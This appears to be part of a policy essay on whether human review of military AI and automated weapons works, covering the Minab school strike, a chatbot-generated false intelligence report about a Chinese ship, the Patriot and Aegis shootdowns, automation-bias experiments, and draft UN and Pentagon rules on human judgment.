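An analyst had caught the mistake as early as 2019, as a reviewer is supposed to do. But the analyst recorded the changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, and the correction never reached the people choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, also lists the missed note and the unconnected systems as the investigators' two central findings.

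If staff did expect Maven to warn them, they made an error of omission, a form of automation bias. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-checks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The change suggests that nobody had clearly settled whether the software or the staff would check for old data. It does not prove that Palantir had been at fault, since a company may add a safeguard it never promised.

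Other accounts give AI a smaller role. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", one people select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The military was mostly using AI to find unknown or moving targets. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, told Reuters that Central Command would have had a long-standing list of potential targets in Iran (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). He said the lesson was to review such lists more often and more closely.

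On that account, the wrong entry would probably have been on the list even without Maven. Maven could still have contributed by allowing commanders to attack so much of the list in one day, which left less time to check each entry. The public evidence does not show whether a slower campaign would have spared the school.

However, lack of time alone is a weak excuse. The school had a website, so an analyst with a recent satellite image and an internet connection could probably have identified it in ten minutes. Checking 1,000 targets at that rate would take 167 hours. A team of 20 could finish in a little over eight hours, while the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team would have needed 21 working days. If a target had been on a list for years, analysts could have checked it long before the war.

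Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target. They would learn little from a "yes", because someone who compared the coordinates with the old database entry would have found that they matched. Allegheny's screeners caught bad scores because they could look at records that were not used in the scores. At Minab, the equivalent of those records was a new photograph or the analyst's note.

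### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an American intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people who knew about it. The Pentagon gave CNN no comment.

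An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and similar data) and reached the false conclusion. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) recounts that the analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Readers apparently took it for conventional analysis because it was in the usual format.

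Unnamed officials caught the error shortly before the planned operation. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were already preparing to board, and military aircraft were in the air. The officials rechecked the intelligence behind the report and found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

People did stop the operation, as good reviewers would, by examining the evidence and not just the finished report. But the analyst, who was best placed to check the chatbot's answer, had passed it on, and those who began planning the operation had accepted it. The mistake was found only in a later check, when very little time was left.

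CNN does not explain what prompted that look. If a final check of the intelligence is routine before such an operation, the case is good evidence for a procedure that other commands could copy. If one officer happened to become suspicious, the military was lucky. The target may also have mattered. One source said the episode "almost started a war", and the risk of fighting China gave officials a strong reason to look again. They had much less reason to recheck one compound on a list of a thousand.

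The case also can't show how often people catch such errors. CNN could have found the same story whether officials quietly correct false reports every week or act on some without learning they were false.

Keating thinks the analyst's behaviour looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, though the analyst may have been careless or short of time. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from. Wharton research described in Defense One (2026) gives this some experimental support. People using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

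A simple precaution would be to label the parts of a report that AI produced and link each one to the original intelligence. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that CNN found American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The Pentagon's principles make personnel responsible for using appropriate judgment, but officers who don't know that a chatbot wrote a report have no particular reason to doubt it.

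### How military review differs from civilian review

Officers checking targets face some of the same problems as judges and insurance doctors, but several conditions make their review harder to do well and harder to study.

Commanders decide how many targets need review. In Iran, an order for an extensive assault led to a thousand targets on the first day, and witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Managers of Australia's Robodebt scheme also set goals for the number of notices, but clerks there were not under the added pressure that falling behind could delay a military campaign.

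An incoming missile can force an army to decide quickly, but the hurry at Minab came from the American plan. The compound had been in the same place for years, and planners could have ordered fewer strikes or started checking sooner. Summers argues that Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and that governments should agree now on which judgments humans must continue to make.

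Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to evaluate the reviewers. Cigna had to hand over internal documents in the lawsuit over its denials, and researchers could study the records of bail cases, but no comparable public record exists for Lavender or Maven. Lawmakers had to demand the Minab findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

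The officers also learn little from their mistakes. After an air strike, drone footage may show that the bomb destroyed the intended building, but not whether the man inside was a militant, so an officer could approve wrong targets for months without finding out. By contrast, a court can see whether a released defendant came back for trial, and investigators in Allegheny County could report whether a family had needed help. People learned about Minab because the victims were schoolchildren and there were videos and satellite images to examine, but there is much less evidence when an algorithm wrongly marks a man in Gaza.

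A person on a target list also cannot appeal. Few patients challenge an insurance denial, but those who do sometimes win, and Uber's drivers took the company to court. A targeted person gets no notice and no chance to point out a mistake, and the decision cannot be reversed after the strike. Relatives may not get an explanation. The Associated Press (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" that has left the Minab families without a resolution. Eight UN experts called for an independent investigation, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), but such an investigation can begin only after people have been killed.

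Armies have an advantage over most civilian offices in that several people with different jobs may look at the same target. In British practice, Summers writes, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. But an extra adviser helps little if everyone relies on the same outdated database entry. An army could test for this problem in peacetime by giving its targeting staff a practice list that includes a few schools and clinics wrongly recorded as military sites, then counting how many reach the final strike plan.

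## Patriot and Aegis: how design and training change reliance on automation

Air-defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves since the 1980s, so there is a longer record than for Lavender or Maven of whether better design and training make human review work. The US Army's Patriot missile system is an especially useful case because the Army investigated the system's failures and then tried to retrain the crews.

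Patriot detects aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The console displayed the computer's conclusions about each object as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed their battery was under attack. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

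Before the second shootdown, commanders had added a safeguard, as Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars*. To allow another check before any launch, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. In automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found the F/A-18 instead and shot it down.

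An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The automatic mode's design made the improvised check fragile. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and it gave operators few chances to influence a decision. Commanders could ask for a second look, but the only way to get one was to use a switch meant for another purpose, and under pressure an officer forgot or did not know what else the switch did.

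The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The equipment that exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links between air-defence systems were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software.

Those procedures would suit a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It shot down friendly aircraft twice, which is roughly once per 20,000 sorties but 18% of the 11 American engagements. A crew looking at a threat icon needed to know the second rate, because it measures how often the target engaged was friendly.

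More distrust would also have been risky. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, but a crew that hesitated over every icon might have let one through.

When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army confident in it. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that crews would rely on it too much, but could not persuade the people who designed the system and its training. Later tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this. According to Hawley, the prevailing culture favoured "trusting the system without question". Officers had also spent 12 years training mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied,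 according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

### What retraining improved and what it did not

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked Hawley's team how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The team recommended giving soldiers real control over firing decisions and training them to a higher level of expertise. The Army had concluded that two people in a van could no longer manage the job alone, and it responded with new software and a new command post modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser.

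The unit that tested these changes in 2006 completed its training sessions, but individuals and crews did not reach the required performance. During the test, they again shot down simulated friendly aircraft, or nearly did, "all-too-frequently" in Hawley's judgment. Army evaluators concluded that the training standard did not fully prepare operators for the new software. Even so, the request to release the software to units mostly ignored these problems.

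By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of launch decisions, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications using cases like those of 2003. But it had not made training substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient at the console. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of later software, particularly when events departed from the script.

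Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. American rules require "positive human control" of such weapons, but he says this may in practice mean little more than a "warm body" at the console. He also doubts that any training can prepare people for long, uneventful monitoring interrupted by a sudden need for expert judgment. Simulators are of limited help because the situations that most require a skilled person are the hardest to reproduce.

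Hawley does not give error rates from before and after the retraining, so his account cannot show how much it helped. He had predicted the problem in 1992, which gave him a reason to report that it persisted, but he also led the Army's effort to fix it, which gave him at least as much reason to report success. His account is strong evidence that an army can agree with the diagnosis and still fail to provide the remedy, but weaker evidence that no remedy exists, because the Army never gave crews the longer training and longer postings he considered necessary. Hawley still favours near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, when people could not keep up.

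### The same automation on Navy ships

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea and has similar levels of automation, up to launching missiles without human input. CSET compares the two to show that the organisation using a system affects how much people rely on it.

| | Army Patriot in 2003 | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode for the whole task | Separate functions that crews can switch on individually |
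| Usual practice | Automatic engagement by default | People make the decision, even with automation available |
| Crew | Two people in a control van | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that identification equipment may fail |

CSET describes the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. The Army's bias could undermine even the semi-automatic mode. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, an operator confirmed the wrong target before Patriot fired. CSET is presumably referring to the Tornado, since Hawley describes the F/A-18 launch as automatic.

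The comparison shows that two services can use much the same technology differently, but not that the Navy's way is safer. Ships and land batteries face different threats, and too few disasters are known to compare accident rates. A Navy training manual from 1991 shows the limits of teaching distrust. It warns that the friend-or-foe equipment may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to look at any contact that does not answer. But if time is short, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. A sceptical crew could still shoot down a friendly aircraft whose equipment had failed.

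### Iran Air 655 and the *Gettysburg*

In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew, who decided whether to fire, reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*.

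Kahn and colleagues, citing CSET's study, treat this as algorithm aversion because the crew rejected the system's correct output. CSET says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, and people cannot distrust a reading they have not taken in. Teaching the crew to trust Aegis would have helped if they had rejected its data, but if they had misread it, a clearer display or a calmer way of passing on reports would have helped. In either case, human control did not protect the passengers.

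Better design might have helped, but it has to come early. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper, contends that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. That may be slightly too strong, since the Army changed Patriot's command post and software after 2003. But Hawley found that the most serious testing came when development was nearly complete and little time or money was left for redesign.

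A more recent Aegis case shows that a larger crew is not enough either. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts both launches within about a minute. The jets had appeared on the screens as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have identified them as friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). Investigators found that the captain had lost situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

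The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser did not challenge the decision strongly enough. Interaction rules could address these failures of training and teamwork. But RNA Media reports that investigators also found tired sailors and serious faults in the ship's tracking and identification systems. The case is therefore a poor test of the Navy's doctrine on its own, though the doctrine was supposed to help crews when their equipment failed.

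### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how often people correctly accept or reject a machine's advice, which accidents cannot show. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

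In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rise to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough about AI to trust it but don't yet see its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course could make operators rely on AI more without making them better at judging it.

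The curve counts good changes as well as bad ones, so a more direct measure is the share of changes made on an AI's advice that corrected a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share was about half for those with little AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so other differences between these people could explain the result. Very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

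The civilian sample is a bigger limitation. Participants averaged 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, so taking advice was often sensible. A later experiment suggests that military personnel perform this task differently, although Horowitz and Kahn had argued that there was no reason to expect this.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Except in its first row, the table covers the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft.

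| | Young civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to make a mistake by following the AI, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, AI background, age and sex. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the source was described as extensively tested (8.5%) than when it was not (4.6%), while the description made little difference to the civilians. This is encouraging for rules that require armies to tell operators how reliable a system is, although the description in the experiment was unrelated to whether the advice was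 right.

The measure in the bottom row, by which cadets rejected good advice as often as civilians did, is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, about 44% of them (roughly 519) with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516, so it appears to include almost every trial with AI advice. If so, a cadet whose first answer was correct, and matched the AI's, would count as having rejected correct advice.

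West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot establish that. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. The cadets were volunteers and not yet serving officers. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests of sergeants and experienced officers, who may have different habits.

The experiment also did not reproduce the boredom that worried the general at the air-defence school. Cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, and they knew an aircraft was about to appear.

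## Proposed rules on human judgment in weapons

Newer rules could require more than the "warm body" that Hawley feared at the Patriot console. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, and President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on them. Both documents rely on human judgment, much as Article 14 of the AI Act relies on human oversight, but neither specifies how well people must judge.

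### What the UN experts agreed

The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have ratified. The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report contains "elements" of a possible agreement and leaves open whether that agreement would be legally binding.

On the last day the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Patriot would therefore seem to count as autonomous even when its crew has to authorise each launch, because it also has an automatic mode. A weapon also counts if officers name only a category of target, such as one model of tank, and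 the weapon chooses which tanks to attack, but not if they send it against a particular formation they have picked out.

The wording on human control changed during the year. In March the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint reported. By the final session it called for "control and human judgment", which Greece, for one, accepted, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns. The new phrase no longer makes clear that a person must exercise the control. A government could argue that software provides the control by keeping a drone inside a ten-kilometre zone, and that the officer who launched the drone provided the judgment.

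The drafts also listed practical measures. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 covered limits on a weapon's mission. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July 2026 draft. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) covers training and bias, and Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) covers accountability. The table dates each version because negotiators kept changing the text.

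| Subject | Measure | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | People can deactivate or neutralise the weapon | September 2026 |
| Changes to the mission | Only a person can change the targets and other mission parameters | September 2026 |
| Targets, area and duration | Limits on what the weapon may attack, where and for how long | December 2025 |
| Interface and understanding | People can understand the weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances | Chair's summary of the adopted report |
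| Testing | States test the weapon in realistic and varied conditions | July 2026 |
| Reliability | The weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way | July 2026 |
| Training | States should train users but do not have to | January 2026 |
| Bias | A clause on bias, which the chair's team reworded | January 2026 |
| Accountability | Responsibility cannot pass to a machine | March 2026 |

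Most of these measures restrict the weapon and do little to help the person supervising it. A clear display would make the weapon easier to understand, but the chair's summary does not mention displays or alerts.

Limiting a weapon's targets can still make the reviewer's job easier. Earlier drafts allowed attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, but the July draft dropped this limit. The ICRC wants it restored, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An officer could correctly approve the bus as a target in the morning, and the weapon could reach it in the afternoon, when it is full of civilians. A tank is much less likely to change in this way, so the officer's approval stays valid for longer.

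In its last week, the group also argued about testing. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation asked to restore the word "realistic", which had disappeared from the paragraph on testing. The word matters for human review because a short test with an alert crew cannot show how the crew would perform after hours of boredom.

Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting. Austria still wanted to negotiate from the remaining text. Human Rights Watch took a similar view in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

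Türkiye joined the consensus on the text but recorded a narrow interpretation of it. In its view, "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It also held that a weapon may act by itself within mission parameters that a person has authorised. If other governments read the text this way, it would not require an army that now approves targets after a glance to change anything.

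### What states wanted in November

In November the CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations. A year earlier, 42 had backed a similar statement.

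On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty that most others want. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favourably.

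Few governments object to human control as such. At the September meeting, Russia called it important for complying with the laws of war, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. That would be like letting each insurer decide what counts as a doctor's review. An army could call a 20-second check human control, and other states would have no agreed standard for objecting.

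China asked for further talks under a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain also wanted a new mandate and stressed that it should have broad support. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), Britain prefers "context-appropriate" human involvement and, like the United States, considers existing law adequate.

Germany and France want a binding agreement that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. Germany wants people to keep control at all times, although the amount of control could vary with the weapon and the situation. France is more flexible about when and how far people must be involved, and counts decisions made while programming the weapon as human involvement.

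The European Defence Fund already makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a condition of its grants. This condition could be stronger than diplomatic language, because a funder can demand evidence before it pays. But if the Fund required only a promise to keep a person "in the loop", a manufacturer could meet the condition with a reviewer who approves everything.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

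The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the ambiguity of the directive's key terms.

The word can reasonably be left open. A crew facing an incoming missile has less time to deliberate than officers planning to bomb a building, so a single standard would suit one of them badly. But the Pentagon could let the standard vary and still make each programme write down what its operators must be able to notice and decide, so that testers have something to measure.

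Other parts of the directive are more precise. The interface must show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. This requirement addresses the kind of confusion that led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. The services must also certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do, and must periodically review that training.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. They must also check how the system performs in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it.

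This senior review has large exceptions:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons.** These attack only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.
- **Certain defensive weapons.** The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that protect bases, crewed ships and some remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles by attacking equipment. For bases and ships, it applies to urgent or mass attacks.
- **Urgent military need.** The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review.

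The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons resembles the loophole that the word "solely" creates in European data law. A weapon can avoid the senior review if an officer selects every target from a machine's list, however little thought the officer gives each one. The weapon must still meet the directive's requirements on testing, interfaces and training.

Patriot and Aegis seem to fit the defensive exemption in their usual role. The exemption has a practical purpose, since commanders need such systems to work quickly against a mass attack. But some of the best-documented failures of human supervision involved these two systems, and the exemption removes a chance for senior officials to ask whether crews can supervise them.

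### The 2026 memorandum and the Senate bill

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September). According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text.

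The memorandum's stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The senator asked how the new version would guard against mistakes by autonomous weapons and by software that recommends targets. Removing only duplicate paperwork could speed up approval without weakening review, but shortening the tests that show whether operators can use a weapon properly would weaken it.

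The update could also change what the directive covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap. CSIS wants the definition to include drones and missiles, and also software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The directive would then cover a future version of Maven that could order strikes by itself, but not one in which officers approve every target.

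Congress may write parts of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would legally require "appropriate levels of human judgment", codify the existing review process, and require ways for operators to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.

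The committee's draft goes further on records. It would require systems to keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Another section would order the Pentagon to assess how using AI affects essential military skills. The assessment could reveal a decline like the one researchers may have found among Polish endoscopists, before a unit needs those skills in combat.

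The draft also encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work as expected, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The testing requirement would be much less effective if the office had too few people to carry it out.

When Liang reported on the bill in the summer, it was still a committee draft, and its passage through Congress was uncertain. The House committee's version requires the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves it more discretion. If the House approach prevailed, a later administration could weaken the requirements without asking Congress.

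### How the clauses compare with civilian law

The table compares the three texts on points that mattered in courts, insurance and public offices. The UN column is based on the drafts and the chair's account of the adopted report.

| Question | UN text | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it define successful review? | Only as compliance with the law | No; "appropriate" has no definition | No known measure of errors caught |
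| Must someone test the person and machine together? | The known clauses concern the weapon | Partly; officials must verify that interface and training allow judgment | Partly; it would codify the existing review and add test criteria |
| Does it limit workload or set a minimum time to decide? | No known limit | No | No known limit |
| Does it give the reviewer authority to refuse? | People must be able to deactivate the weapon | It requires procedures for deactivation but does not protect those who use them | It requires a means to intervene or stop |
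| Can outsiders check the records? | The July draft requires traceability; no known right of access | "Relevant personnel" can audit the technology | It requires records and an incident database; public access is unclear |

The directive comes closest to requiring that the operator and machine be tested together. Its definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so a tester cannot pass the weapon by blaming the operator. But officials have to show only that the system allows good judgment. Operators might have a display that shows everything they need to spot a wrong target and still miss most wrong targets during a long shift.

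A test also needs a pass mark, and officials need to respect it. They mostly did not after the 2006 test of Patriot crews. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but gives no number. It has officials oversee work on minimum thresholds for how well autonomous systems perform, but a threshold for the weapon alone would not cover the crew's performance.

Another weakness is that its definition of an unintended attack may not cover a strike on a target chosen from outdated information. The definition covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The crew that shot down the British Tornado believed they were firing at a missile, so their mistake clearly counts. At Minab, officers may have meant to hit the school building because of the outdated database entry. The definition also includes unacceptable harm to bystanders,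 which might cover such a strike, but a tester who only compared the approved targets with what the missiles hit would record a success.

None of the known clauses limits the reviewer's workload. The texts limit how long the weapon may operate, but not how long a person has to decide. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, each of which picks a target every five minutes and attacks unless the operator objects. If checking a target takes 30 seconds, the operator has ten minutes of checking to do every five minutes, so at least half the attacks go ahead unchecked, even if the operator has a clear display, proper training and a working stop button.

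A fixed minimum time would be a poor solution for missile defence, where waiting could kill the people the system protects. The rules could instead require each military to use tests to set a maximum number of drones per operator for each type of mission. If the operator above had to check every target, the limit would be ten drones, even if the operator never rested.

Operators who have a stop button may also lack the authority to use it, as some Polish job-centre advisers learned. A soldier who stops an attack may face a commander who thinks the delay cost lives. The directive requires operators to take "appropriate care", which could support a soldier who refuses, but it does not specify whose decision prevails or protect the soldier's career.

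The directive does not mention automation bias either, whereas Article 14 at least does. The directive's only reference to bias is a promise to minimise unintended bias in the AI itself.

The Senate draft's records could make the greatest practical difference. Investigators could compare what the system recommended with what the operator saw and did. A database of near misses would include cases that death counts leave out, such as the second jet that the *Gettysburg* almost hit. But the records would also need to include which files the operator opened and how long the decision took.

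Much of this data would have to stay secret, and Türkiye insisted that the UN text should not force states to share source code or training data. A legislature could still arrange independent checks by giving inspectors security clearances. Under the directive, however, every member of the working group that advises on approvals must be a federal employee or on active duty, so the people who check whether human review works would be colleagues of those who want to field the weapon.

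## Whether the evidence favours regulating the interface or prohibiting the weapons

If soldiers check a machine's targets no better than Cigna's doctors checked claims, rules that rely on human judgment will protect few people, and a ban looks more attractive. The argument from the civilian evidence to a ban has four steps:

1. Laws that require a person to review an algorithm often produce nominal oversight.
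2. Soldiers review under worse conditions than civilian officials do.
3. Human-machine interaction rules would therefore reassure the public without reliably preventing wrongful attacks.
4. States should therefore prohibit autonomous weapons.

### Who argues this

Papers that defend one of these steps often don't draw the conclusion. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly the same claim about civilian systems that step 3 makes about weapons. It compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because a company can mention a person to make its system look safe without showing what difference the person makes. But it doesn't call for a weapons ban. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) gives evidence for step 2 from three kinds of military system, yet keeps human control as the goal.

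The campaigners want a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports how many states backed one halfway through November's conference. But a binding treaty need not be a complete ban. Human Rights Watch has asked for a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, which implies that other systems can have it. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) noted that many supporters of a ban had themselves proposed requiring human control. Evidence that such control tends to become nominal is therefore a problem for the campaign as well as for its opponents. A campaigner could reply that a person who finds and chooses a target exercises more control than one who approves a machine's choice.

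One moral argument for a ban does not depend on any of the four steps. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), an ICRC expert objected that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". On that view, the weapon wrongs the people it kills even if it always selects the right targets, so no test of its operators could justify it. This objection covers fewer weapons than the four-step argument because it does not apply to systems that target missiles rather than people. It may also cover some strikes that humans approve, because an officer who spends one second on a name has hardly considered the person being targeted.

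The ICRC has a legal argument too. In its August working paper, it finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the laws of war, for example by killing wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons. Better oversight might reduce the risk of unlawful attacks but would do little to prevent the weapons from spreading.

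### Do the civilian failures carry over to war?

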